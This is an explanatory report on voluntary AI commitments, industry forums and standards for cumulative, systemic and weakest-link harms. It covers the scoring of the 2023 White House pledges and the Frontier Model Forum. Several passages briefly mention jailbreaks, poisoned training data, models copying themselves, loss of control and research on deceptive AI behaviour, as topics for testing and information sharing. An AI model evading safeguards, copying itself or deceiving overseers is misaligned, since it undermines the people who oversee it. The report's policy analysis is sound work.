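# Joint Action on AI Harms: Industry Forums, Standards Bodies and Voluntary Commitments to Governments

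## Why some AI harms call for joint action

Since 2023, AI developers have made commitments to governments, founded industry bodies and joined the committees that write technical standards. Much of this work concerns harms that no company can prevent alone. Some of these harms result from the combined effect of many companies' products, and others persist because customers refused by one company can go to another. Most of the arrangements are voluntary, and whether they can work depends a good deal on how the harm arises.

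### Cumulative and systemic harm

A cumulative harm is small in each use or system but serious once many of them add up. For example, one chatbot answer that is a little too confident about a contested question hardly matters, but millions of them, from several companies' chatbots, may lead people to treat an open question as closed. *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), identifies this as a particular concern with generative AI and notes that every design choice behind such an effect may be lawful.

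The law copes badly with harm that builds up from many small contributions. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, compared it with pollution, where a single discharge can be fairly harmless but many together cause damage. People may not notice that an AI system has affected them, or may find their own loss too small to justify a lawsuit. When many organisations each contribute a little, it is also hard to make any of them feel responsible.

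The amount of cumulative harm AI has caused is uncertain. Kommerskollegium concedes that researchers still dispute the size of effects such as filter bubbles, in which people see mostly what they already agree with. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that focusing on vivid catastrophes leads people to overlook harms that build up through daily use. However, it uses social media only to identify mechanisms to investigate, and does not assume that repeated AI use is harmful.

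Systemic harm is harm to a whole society, market or institution, often because many actors depend on the same systems. Hiring is the best-studied example. If every employer uses the same screening software, an error in it can lead all of them to reject an applicant, rather than just one. Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled this shared dependence, called algorithmic monoculture, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021).

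In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) examined the records of one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants play online games, and the company's models turn the results into "recommend" or "do not recommend". The records cover about 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent were not recommended for any of them, compared with 4 per cent of those who applied to ten.

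Even if decisions were independent, some people would be rejected everywhere by chance. The models rejected 41.8 per cent of applications on average, so about 3 per cent of people applying to four positions would be rejected by all of them (0.418⁴ ≈ 0.03), as would about 1 in 6,000 of those applying to ten. The researchers used a more careful baseline, based on each position's actual rejection rate, and found that rejection from every position was more common than independent decisions would produce, however many positions people applied to.

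Even without a shared vendor, employers may tend to reject the same applicants because some people suit fewer jobs. Bommasani and colleagues compared their figures with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, where rejections did match what independent decisions would produce. But the invented applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, which left employers little to agree on, so the comparison supports the monoculture explanation less firmly than it first appears. When pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. An applicant would still need about 25 applications, compared with 10 if decisions were independent, to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1 per cent.

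*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) raises a different objection. If employers fill a fixed number of jobs from one shared ranking, the first employer takes the top candidate, the second takes the next, and so on. Rejection by one employer then doesn't mean rejection by all, and as many people find work as before, though perhaps not the same people. The paper acknowledges that the result changes if employers apply a fixed pass mark. A pymetrics recommendation is roughly that kind of pass mark. So the evidence is stronger for exclusion from interviews than for a rise in unemployment.

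Using different models may not fully solve the problem, because models from different companies make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) modelled employers who screen résumés with language models. Applicants were somewhat more likely to be rejected by every employer when all the employers used one company's models, or all used the latest models, than when they chose models at random. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) adds that correlated biases make exclusion more common in some groups than in others.

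When companies agree to reduce a cumulative harm, each company's improvement lowers the total. But joint action can also create a harm. If ten employers agree to use the same carefully audited screening model, an applicant whom the model misjudges loses all ten chances, even though each employer may have become fairer by its own measure.

### The narrower meaning in EU law

European law defines "systemic risk" much more narrowly. Article 3 of the EU AI Act covers only risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which are models that can do a wide range of tasks. Capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable damage to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.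 It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the models.

Few companies fall under this definition. The EU AI Act's *General-Purpose AI Models* chapter presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for these models, assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks these providers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over the AI; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

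The pymetrics models fall outside this definition because they do a single job. They are probably "high-risk" systems, a separate legal category whose obligations the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has postponed. Millions of slightly overconfident chatbot answers also fit the definition poorly, because weaker models can produce them just as well. Writers outside EU law generally use "systemic risk" more broadly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts effects on jobs and human autonomy as systemic risks, and *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) lists harm that builds up through widespread, repeated practices as a source of systemic risk.

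### Why one company does too little

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) starts from the reasons a company already has to be careful. Safer products tend to sell better and cause fewer costly accidents, so a company sure of being first to market would invest in safety to the extent that regulators, courts and customers rewarded it. Competition can push investment below that level. The result is a collective-action problem, in which all the companies would gain if all took care, but each gains more by leaving the cost to the others.

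Suppose ten equal companies can each install a safety filter for $1 million a year. Each filter protects the whole industry's reputation, a benefit worth $3 million, or $300,000 per company. A company that acts alone pays $1 million and gets $300,000 back. If all ten act, each pays $1 million and gets $3 million. Yet any one of them would do better by dropping out, because it would pay nothing and still get $2.7 million from the other nine filters.

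The sum counts only what companies lose. Many of the costs fall on people outside the industry, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares to pollution and tobacco. The sum also leaves out the customers a company can lose when its filter blocks some harmless requests along with the harmful ones, since annoyed users can switch to a rival that has no filter.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a large accident caused by one developer's carelessness could devastate the entire AI industry, much as the Three Mile Island accident damaged public trust in nuclear energy, and that most of the losses would fall on the developer's competitors. Companies can't easily solve this problem among themselves because they distrust one another, they struggle to make credible promises, and antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to.

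This argument is mostly theoretical. The *International AI Safety Report* noted in 2025 that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. It relied instead on evidence from other industries, such as early airlines with low profit margins, which sometimes cut corners on safety. That evidence makes underinvestment in AI safety likely but doesn't show how large it is.

### Ten image generators

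In a market split equally among ten image generators, nine might block sexual images of real people while the tenth does not.

Some harmful images appear by accident, as when someone asks for an actor on a beach and gets a nude. Filters reduce this accidental harm roughly in proportion to the share of use they cover. If it happens 100 times a day across the market and the nine filters work perfectly, about 10 cases a day remain. If the tenth generator had only 2 per cent of the market, about 2 would remain.

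If 100 people are determined to make such an image, 90 of them start at a generator that refuses, then try another. Someone who tries generators in random order takes five or six attempts on average to reach the tenth, which allows it, and only one attempt once its name gets around. All 100 succeed. This is a weakest-link harm, in which the least careful provider determines how much harm occurs because a person refused by one provider can go to another.

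Most real cases lie somewhere between. If a share *q* of the people whom the nine generators refuse go on to the tenth, 0.1 + 0.9*q* of the original harm remains. That is 10 per cent if nobody goes on, and 55 per cent if half do. If everyone does, the filters don't reduce the harm at all, and the tenth company gets more traffic.

The distinction comes from the economist Jack Hirshleifer's work on public goods, which benefit everyone, including people who don't contribute. Some public goods depend on the total of all contributions, while others depend on the smallest, like a sea wall that is only as good as its lowest stretch. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory and confirmed its prediction that free riding, or leaving others to do the contributing, would be least under the weakest-link rule. Someone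 who neglects a stretch of the wall gets flooded along with the neighbours, and so has good reason to maintain it.

However, the harm falls on the people in the pictures rather than on the tenth company, which gains the customers its rivals refuse. So an agreement among the largest few providers can remove most accidental harm, but to prevent weakest-link harm it has to include the provider with the strongest incentive to stay out.

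A law can bind that provider. The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, in force since 27 July 2026, bans placing AI systems on the EU market if they generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems whose purpose is to generate such images, and systems that foreseeably generate them and lack reasonable safeguards. It applies to all ten providers, but only within the EU.

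### Forums, standards and commitments

Most joint action takes one of three forms, which differ in who writes the rules, who checks and what follows a breach.

| Instrument | Who writes the rules | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry forum | The member companies, which fund and run it | Usually the members themselves | At most, loss of membership |
| Technical standard | A committee of experts in a recognised standards body | The company, a customer or an outside auditor | Loss of a certificate or a contract, and sometimes legal trouble |
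| Voluntary commitment | Companies, often in negotiation with a government | Often nobody in particular | Bad publicity, but no penalty of its own |

The Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI developers fund, belongs in the first row, and the eight commitments that the White House obtained from companies in 2023 belong in the last. A forum or a commitment on its own is usually self-regulation, meaning rules that an industry writes and applies to itself. In co-regulation, a law or a public regulator backs rules that industry helped to write. For example, companies choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice, but signatories use it to meet duties that bind them whether or not they sign. Standards can work in a similar way. Under EU law, a company that follows an officially recognised "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements.

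### Telling whether anything changed

Evidence about these instruments comes at three levels: output (what companies published or signed), behaviour (what they did differently) and outcome (whether harm fell). Suppose the nine image companies sign a pledge. The signatures are output. If testers send the same 1,000 abusive prompts before and after the pledge, and refusals rise from 600 to 950, behaviour has changed. A fall in the number of people who find fake nudes of themselves online would be an outcome, and the pledge could do very well on the first two levels without causing one.

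Published documents are the easiest evidence to find. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These policies set out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The researchers found limited evidence on whether risk-management practices work in the real world, partly because there is so little incident reporting.

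Even if harm clearly falls after an agreement, the agreement may have contributed nothing. To credit the agreement, one has to know what would have happened without it. Companies may promise what they already do or were about to do, and the companies most willing to sign may be those that were already careful. New laws, newspaper scandals and better technology can also reduce harm in the same year as a pledge.

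Researchers in the hiring study could learn how applicants would have fared at positions they never applied to, because a pymetrics model always gives the same output for the same input. They can't directly observe what would have happened without the commitments companies made to the White House in 2023. In such cases, researchers usually compare companies that joined a scheme with companies that did not, before and after it began, as they have done for self-regulation in older industries such as chemicals.

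With a weakest-link harm, comparing the companies that signed a pledge with those that did not can mislead badly. Suppose each of the ten generators produced 10 abusive images a day before the pledge. Nine companies sign, and the abusers move to the tenth, which now produces 100 a day while the other nine produce none. The comparison would make the pledge look like a great success, although the daily total is still 100.

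## The 2023 White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments on AI. Eight more companies signed that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple followed in July 2024. These were the first major promises that leading AI companies made to a government, and researchers have since scored every signatory on them.

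The commitments were a stopgap. In September the White House called them an "important bridge to government action" and said it was preparing an executive order. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS said in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that they were a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation. Fortune (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that some pledges called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

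### The eight promises

Under the first commitment in the July text, published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies red-team their models, which means people deliberately try to make them do harmful things. Employees and independent experts both take part, and they give "significant attention" to weapons, cyber-attacks, the use of tools and physical systems, a model's ability to copy itself, and societal risks such as bias. The text doesn't specify how much testing is enough or what result should stop a release.

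The second commitment calls for joint action most directly. Companies promise to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They also promise to set up or join a forum for developing common standards. Four of the seven companies founded the Frontier Model Forum the same month.

In the third commitment, companies agree to store unreleased model weights securely, limit access to staff who need it, and watch for threats from insiders. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In the fourth, companies agree to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, through prizes or the "bug bounty" schemes that software companies already run.

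In the fifth commitment, companies agree to develop watermarks or provenance data, which records where content came from, for AI-made sound and images. They also agree to develop tools for checking whether content came from their systems. This addresses a cumulative harm. Fakes from many generators could together lead people to doubt genuine photographs, and a company can't prevent that by labeling only its own output.

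The fifth commitment has large gaps. It excludes text, as well as any sound or image that people can easily tell from reality. It covers only systems introduced after the company has developed its watermark and sets no deadline for doing so, which means a company that never finished its watermark would have no system to label.

The sixth commitment is the most concrete, because companies promise to publish reports and a missing report is easy to notice. The reports must cover every significant new model in scope, including its capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, and safety test results. Companies may withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. They must include a "discussion" of societal risks such as bias, but they don't have to provide any particular measurement. Each report covers only one model, so if ten companies each accurately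 reported that their chatbot was slightly overconfident, no report would cover the combined effect.

The seventh commitment, to prioritise research on societal risks, has the loosest wording. Its heading mentions bias, discrimination and privacy. The explanation commits companies "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", advancing safety research and privacy, protecting children and managing the risks of AI. A company would find this hard to break, since publishing one privacy paper a year would arguably count as advancing privacy.

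The eighth commitment is mostly about AI's benefits. Companies agree to support AI for problems such as climate change and early cancer detection, to train students and workers, and to help citizens understand the technology.

### Which models the promises covered

Five of the eight commitments apply only to models or systems "in scope": those on testing, model weights, rewards for reporting flaws, provenance and public reports. In July 2023, the scope clause covered generative models that were "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. So the clause excluded every model then on the market and any new model that only matched the best of them.

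The word "current" is ambiguous. If it meant July 2023, the clause would gradually cover most major models as ordinary products overtook GPT-4. If it meant the day of each release, the clause would cover only models that beat everything already available, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leader would never have to test anything under it.

The July clause in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covered only new models more capable than the best in the industry. When a second group of companies signed in September, the clause covered new models more capable than the company's own best. Suppose the industry's best model rates 100 on some scale of capability, and a smaller company's best rates 60. If the smaller company releases a model rated 70, only the September clause covers it. Without this change, companies such as Cohere might have signed promises that never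 applied to their models. But both clauses exclude a cheap new model rated 55, even if 50 million people use it.

The September text also added that companies need to test for the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and that their testing and information sharing must be consistent with privacy law and existing contracts. The relevance condition is sensible for a company whose product could hardly help anyone build a weapon, but it lets each company judge what is relevant. Neither text makes clear whether the seven July signatories moved to the new wording.

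A capability threshold makes sense for dangers that only the strongest models pose, but it is a poor fit for provenance, because a voice generator that only matches last year's best can still imitate a family member's voice.

### Scoring the sixteen companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from their wording. It scored 16 companies on each indicator, for a total of 480 scores. It used only what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks and press reports. For indicators that concerned a particular model, it assessed the company's flagship.

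Two researchers separately scored all 480 items and agreed on 363 (75.6 per cent). The whole team then settled the rest. About half the final scores were passes, so random scoring would have produced agreement about half the time. The initial agreement was well above that, but many of the judgements were difficult. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

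The average score was 52 or 53 per cent, depending on the version of the paper. OpenAI passed 25 of the 30 indicators and came first with 83 per cent, and Apple came last with 13 per cent. In the conference version, Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic 80 per cent, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. No other company scored above 53.

Adding up the detailed company tables gives these totals for each commitment:

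| Commitment | Indicators | Passes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 3 | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| 2. Information sharing | 4 | 33 of 64 | 52% |
| 3. Security of model weights | 3 | 11 of 48 | 23% |
| 4. Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 11 of 32 | 34% |
| 5. Provenance | 4 | 59 of 64 | 92% |
| 6. Public reporting | 7 | 72 of 112 | 64% |
| 7. Research on societal risks | 4 | 35 of 64 | 55% |
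| 8. Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 17 of 48 | 35% |

The provenance score is high partly because eight companies had flagship models that produced neither sound nor images, and so passed all four indicators. The other eight averaged about 84 per cent, still the best result for any commitment. Six of those eight sit on the steering committee of C2PA, a coalition that develops a shared provenance standard. Apple had said it would label AI-generated images, but the researchers found no evidence that it had started and gave it zero.

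In their public reporting, companies were most open about what helps to sell a model. All 16 described their model's capabilities, and 15 listed uses they considered inappropriate. But only seven reported on societal risks, and only five published the results of adversarial tests. Five met the standard for reporting safety evaluations. Microsoft, IBM, Nvidia and Cohere fell short because the safety results they published left out severe risks, such as help with chemical or biological weapons.

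The societal-risk scores call for some caution, because another scorer could reasonably have failed OpenAI and passed Meta. OpenAI passed because it had assessed weapons risks and its model's effects on different occupations. Meta reported tests for weapons, cybersecurity and child safety, but failed because it had left out fairness and bias.

For the seventh commitment, 12 companies received a pass for safety research, 11 for protecting children and 10 for privacy. Only two, Google and Inflection, showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams. Some passes were easy to get. Several companies earned the child protection pass by working with Thorn, an organisation that fights child sexual abuse. Meta passed partly on that basis, even though its platforms use end-to-end encryption, which Wang and colleagues note hides such abuse from detection. They also question whether commitments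 this general mean anything.

None of the four indicators covers research on bias, although the heading of the seventh commitment mentions it. Adobe had published research on fairness in AI but got no credit, because the researchers did not count it as safety research. The indicators also do not cover the combined harm from many companies' systems. The 55 per cent is therefore a very weak measure of how much the companies were studying society-wide harm.

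### How 17 per cent became 23

The paper's most striking figure is an average of 17 per cent for the security of model weights. It comes from three indicators:

- Four companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI) described security controls for their weights, which is 25 per cent of the 16.
- Only Anthropic described a programme for detecting insider threats, or 6 per cent.
- Three companies (Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) showed that they limited access to staff who needed it, or 19 per cent.

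That makes eight passes out of a possible 48, or 16.7 per cent. However, Palantir also passes all three indicators in the detailed tables, on the grounds that it doesn't develop frontier models. Those three passes bring the total to 11 out of 48, or 22.9 per cent, the average given in the body of the conference paper. The abstract gives the average as 17 per cent and counts Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero. Without Palantir, the total is 8 out of 45, or 18 per cent.

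These figures measure how much companies disclosed. IBM and Nvidia, which sell security services to other businesses, both scored zero because they didn't say they used such measures on their own models. A score of zero therefore doesn't show that a company left its weights unprotected. A company may have good reason not to describe its defences, since the details could help a thief. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each indicator, so others could probably disclose more without harm. That seems right for a simple statement that an insider-threat programme exists.

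The commitment also matters less for companies that let people download their models' weights, as Meta does with Llama. It covers "proprietary and unreleased" weights, and these companies need to protect their weights from theft only until they release them.

### What the scores say about the pledge

On every commitment, a company that had published no evidence of keeping its promise scored zero, even if it had kept it. Apart from the reports in the sixth commitment, companies had not promised to publish such evidence, so the scores probably understate how far they kept their promises.

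Scores were also higher because the tables include 36 passes for indicators that did not apply, such as watermarks for companies that make no images. Without those 36 items, the average falls from 53 to 49 per cent. Half of Palantir's 14 passes were of this kind.

The bigger difficulty is that nobody scored the companies before they signed. The researchers searched for anything companies had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first signing. Some passes rest on even older evidence, so the White House pledge can't have caused them. Salesforce passed on child protection because of a source from 2019, and two of Meta's passes and Scale AI's pass for listing inappropriate uses rest on documents from 2022.

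The pledge could have added at most about three points if the same 16 companies had already scored 50 per cent in June 2023, but it might have mattered a great deal if they had scored 25 per cent. The study cannot show which case is closer to the truth. It also scored only signatories, so there is no comparison with companies that never signed.

On the first anniversary of the pledge, *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less progress on information sharing, rewards for reporting flaws and public reporting. This earlier check has the same problem, because companies could easily list things they had done since July 2023 without showing which of them they would have done without the pledge.

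The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because membership itself earned a company passes on two indicators for sharing information. Without those indicators, members average 73 per cent and the rest 42 per cent, so most of the gap remains.

This doesn't show that the Forum made its members more careful, since Amazon and Meta joined only in May 2024, seven months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. Company size doesn't explain much either, since Apple and Nvidia, two of the world's largest companies, scored 13 and 50 per cent.

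The July signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45 per cent, but the signing date may not explain the gap. Six of the seven July signatories are also the six Forum members. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, about the same as the weaker companies in the September group, though one company is thin evidence.

More likely, the commitments suited these six companies from the start. The July scope clause named only models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon. Companies that build general-purpose models tend to publish long technical reports about them, and a company such as Adobe or Salesforce has less reason to test whether its models can copy themselves or help someone make biological weapons. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better.

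### Three recommendations

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, stating a specific goal and describing the evidence that would show a company had met it. For example, "protect children" might become a promise to test every image model for its ability to produce abuse material and to publish the failure rate.

The second recommendation is to fit commitments to companies' roles. The White House asked much the same of all 16 companies, although some mainly develop models and others mainly build products on them. The separate 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse partly fixed this by setting different duties for different companies.

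Finally, the public should be able to check what companies do. The researchers suggest that each company publish a report six months after signing, listing its actions under each commitment. They praise Anthropic for a web page that already did something similar. A good report would also include what had changed because of the pledge, which their own study couldn't show. Companies would still be assessing themselves, so without outside checks the reports could be flattering.

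### Whether companies have become more open since

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives some idea of what happened after 2024. It scores major AI developers on 100 indicators of how open they are about matters such as their training data, computing power, safety tests and the effects of their models. The study that scored the White House commitments borrowed the index's method, and two of its researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also worked on the index.

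The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. Companies submitted their own reports for the first time in 2024, and each disclosed new information relevant to about 17 indicators on average. The average score fell to 41 in the December 2025 edition. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes this fall as a reversal of the earlier progress.

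The 17-point fall in the average score looks worse than it was. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, the team changed the indicators and made several of them harder to meet, so the two years aren't directly comparable. Four of the 13 companies were also new to the index, with scores of 14, 14, 26 and 32. Without them, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall.

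Even so, some companies became less open. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but it did not do so in 2025. Of the companies the team contacted in 2025, 30 per cent agreed to submit their own reports, down from 74 per cent in 2024. Part of that drop may be due to differences in which companies the team contacted. All nine companies scored in both years submitted a report in 2024, and all but Anthropic and Mistral did so again in 2025.

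Six of the 13 companies had signed the White House commitments. IBM's score rose to 95, the highest in the history of the index, while the other five companies' scores fell: Amazon's by 2 points, Anthropic's by 5, Google's by 6, OpenAI's by 14 and Meta's from 60 to 31, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports. The stricter criteria could easily explain the small drops, but they are less likely to explain Meta's.

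The published group averages imply that the six signatories averaged about 48 and the seven other companies about 35. But IBM accounts for most of that difference. The other five signatories, all Forum members, averaged a little under 40. They ranked at the top on the White House scores but in the middle of this index. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one.

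The index suggests that a general pledge of openness in 2023 was not enough to keep companies open. It doesn't show that any company broke a promise, because the commitments never covered much of what it measures, such as disclosure of training data sources. The two lowest scorers, xAI and Midjourney, had never signed. Midjourney's absence matters for weakest-link harms because it makes an image generator.

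### After the change of administration

Donald Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the companies' commitments "were not undone", according to Wang and colleagues. There was little to undo, because the White House had created no mechanism to monitor them. The Biden administration had said in 2023 that it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities, and those reminders ended when it left office. The text of the commitments is now in a government archive.

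It is unclear whether all the commitments still apply. The companies intended them to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force, but the clause doesn't specify which country's regulations count or who decides when they cover enough. The EU AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act now regulate some of the same models, so a company could argue that they have replaced parts of the pledge, though that argument would be weak for the promises on cancer research or education.

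### Could a regulator enforce the promises?

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the commitments gave "some measure of accountability" until binding rules arrived. Part of that accountability is the bad publicity a company would risk by breaking a commitment. The most plausible way to enforce the commitments legally is consumer-protection law, which can penalise a company for misleading the public with a promise it had no duty to make.

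Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. It has used Section 5 many times against companies that broke promises in their privacy policies.

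Enforcement tends to be slow. The FTC usually starts by obtaining an order that forbids the company to repeat the deception, and the heaviest penalties come only if the company violates that order. For example, Facebook agreed in 2011 to settle charges over its privacy promises, and in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

The White House pledge would be an awkward basis for an FTC case because the companies made their promises to a government, and few of their customers will have read them. The case would be easier if a company had repeated a promise in its advertising or on a product page. The FTC could also point to a specific broken promise if a company released a model clearly within scope and published no report on it, but it would struggle to prove that a company had failed to "advance privacy".

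Companies' later claims to have kept their promises may be riskier for them, because these are statements about present facts. Wang and colleagues disagreed with several such claims. Salesforce said its bug bounty scheme fulfilled the commitment on reporting flaws, but hadn't specified that the scheme covered its AI systems. Meta said it had met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing beyond what was already public. These claims look more like generous readings of vague promises than deception, but a flatly false one could give the FTC a case.

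Unlike outside researchers, the FTC can demand internal documents, so a company couldn't protect itself by publishing nothing. But the president appoints the agency's leaders, and they may have little interest in enforcing an agreement that a previous president arranged. State attorneys general can bring cases under similar state laws.

Even a successful case would address only some of the harms. The law on deception protects people whom a company has misled about its product. Someone who appears in a fake photograph may never have been a customer of the company whose model produced it or heard any of its promises.

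## The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, five days after promising the White House that they would set up or join such a body. AIwire's *Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic Form Coalition for Responsible AI* (2023) reported that the launch came amid growing scrutiny from governments and society. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In June 2026, the Forum's executive director still listed only these six members in testimony to Congress, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026).

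### Members, money and governance

To join, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. This definition lets in companies somewhat behind the leaders. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, a company must also publish guidelines for assessing risks, have safety reviews that can delay or stop a release, support outside research, and help fund the Forum for at least three years.

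These conditions help members trust each other with sensitive information, but they also keep out careless companies, which matter most for weakest-link harms. xAI is not a member, and neither is any Chinese developer.

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations. Such bodies may lobby, but the Forum's *Our mission* page rules it out. Each member has one seat on the board, and four of the six board members listed for 2024–2025 worked in policy or public affairs. In the Forum's founding text, *Our purpose*, the companies promised an advisory board with a "diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". Neither the Forum's description of its governance nor its latest annual report mentions one.

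Members' fees fund the Forum. Its revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report* for those years. Programmes took 61 per cent of spending in 2025, up from 55 per cent, and administration took 35 per cent. If spending roughly matched revenue, the programmes cost about $1.8 million in 2025. The annual report doesn't give the number of staff, but a budget of this size could hardly pay for more than about 15 people.

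### What the Forum works on

The Forum focuses on severe risks to public safety and security, especially chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats. The annual report lists four workstreams: AI-Bio, AI-Cyber, AI Security (protecting the models themselves) and Frontier AI Frameworks, which helps companies write and apply their safety frameworks. By 2026 the Forum's website also listed AI-Nuclear.

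Most of the work results in documents. The AI-Bio group, for example, brought together biosafety experts from inside and outside the companies. It then published a classification of biological safety tests, advice on which results to make public, and a brief on how capable a model must be in biology before it needs further tests or stronger safeguards.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs, five technical reports and one research update up to 31 July 2026. None has a title about bias, employment or the quality of public information. The Forum does not focus on problems such as hiring software that rejects the same applicants everywhere or chatbots that give millions of slightly overconfident answers. Its membership rules require companies to acknowledge "societal risks" and support independent studies of them, but no workstream deals with these risks.

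A narrow focus is reasonable because competitors can agree that nobody should get help with a biological weapon much more easily than they can agree on what counts as a biased answer. But it also means the leading developers' main forum does little about most cumulative harms.

### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's four founders and several philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023. It is a $12 million fund for outside research. The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work on biological safety tests, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI. In November 2025, a second round gave just over $5.2 million to 11 recipients for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. Of all the topics funded, synthetic content is the closest to the quality of public information.

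The two rounds add up to about $9.2 million. The Forum reports a total of more than $10 million, which may include grants made outside the two rounds.

The annual report describes work by two grantees. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, many with photographs from real experiments. SecureBio and its co-authors reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8 per cent correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts to test whether a model would help someone develop a bacterial weapon. It was withholding them while reviewers considered whether publishing them would be dangerous.

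The virology test is probably the best evidence that the Forum has changed what companies do. OpenAI and Anthropic have used it to assess new models, and so has xAI, which is not a member. But if the Forum had not paid for the test, another funder of biosecurity research might have.

The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund at first. The Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum, an association of AI developers, now manages grants to the people who test its members' products, which creates a conflict of interest even if every grant so far has been sensible.

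### The information-sharing agreement

Before the Forum had a formal agreement, it arranged for companies to brief each other on work they were publishing. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. It did the same for OpenAI's reports on people misusing its models.

In March 2025, all the members signed a voluntary agreement that gave this sharing a legal basis. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of information:

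- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could undermine a model's safety, security or intended working, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulate them. Members may share information on who is behind an attack and how it works.
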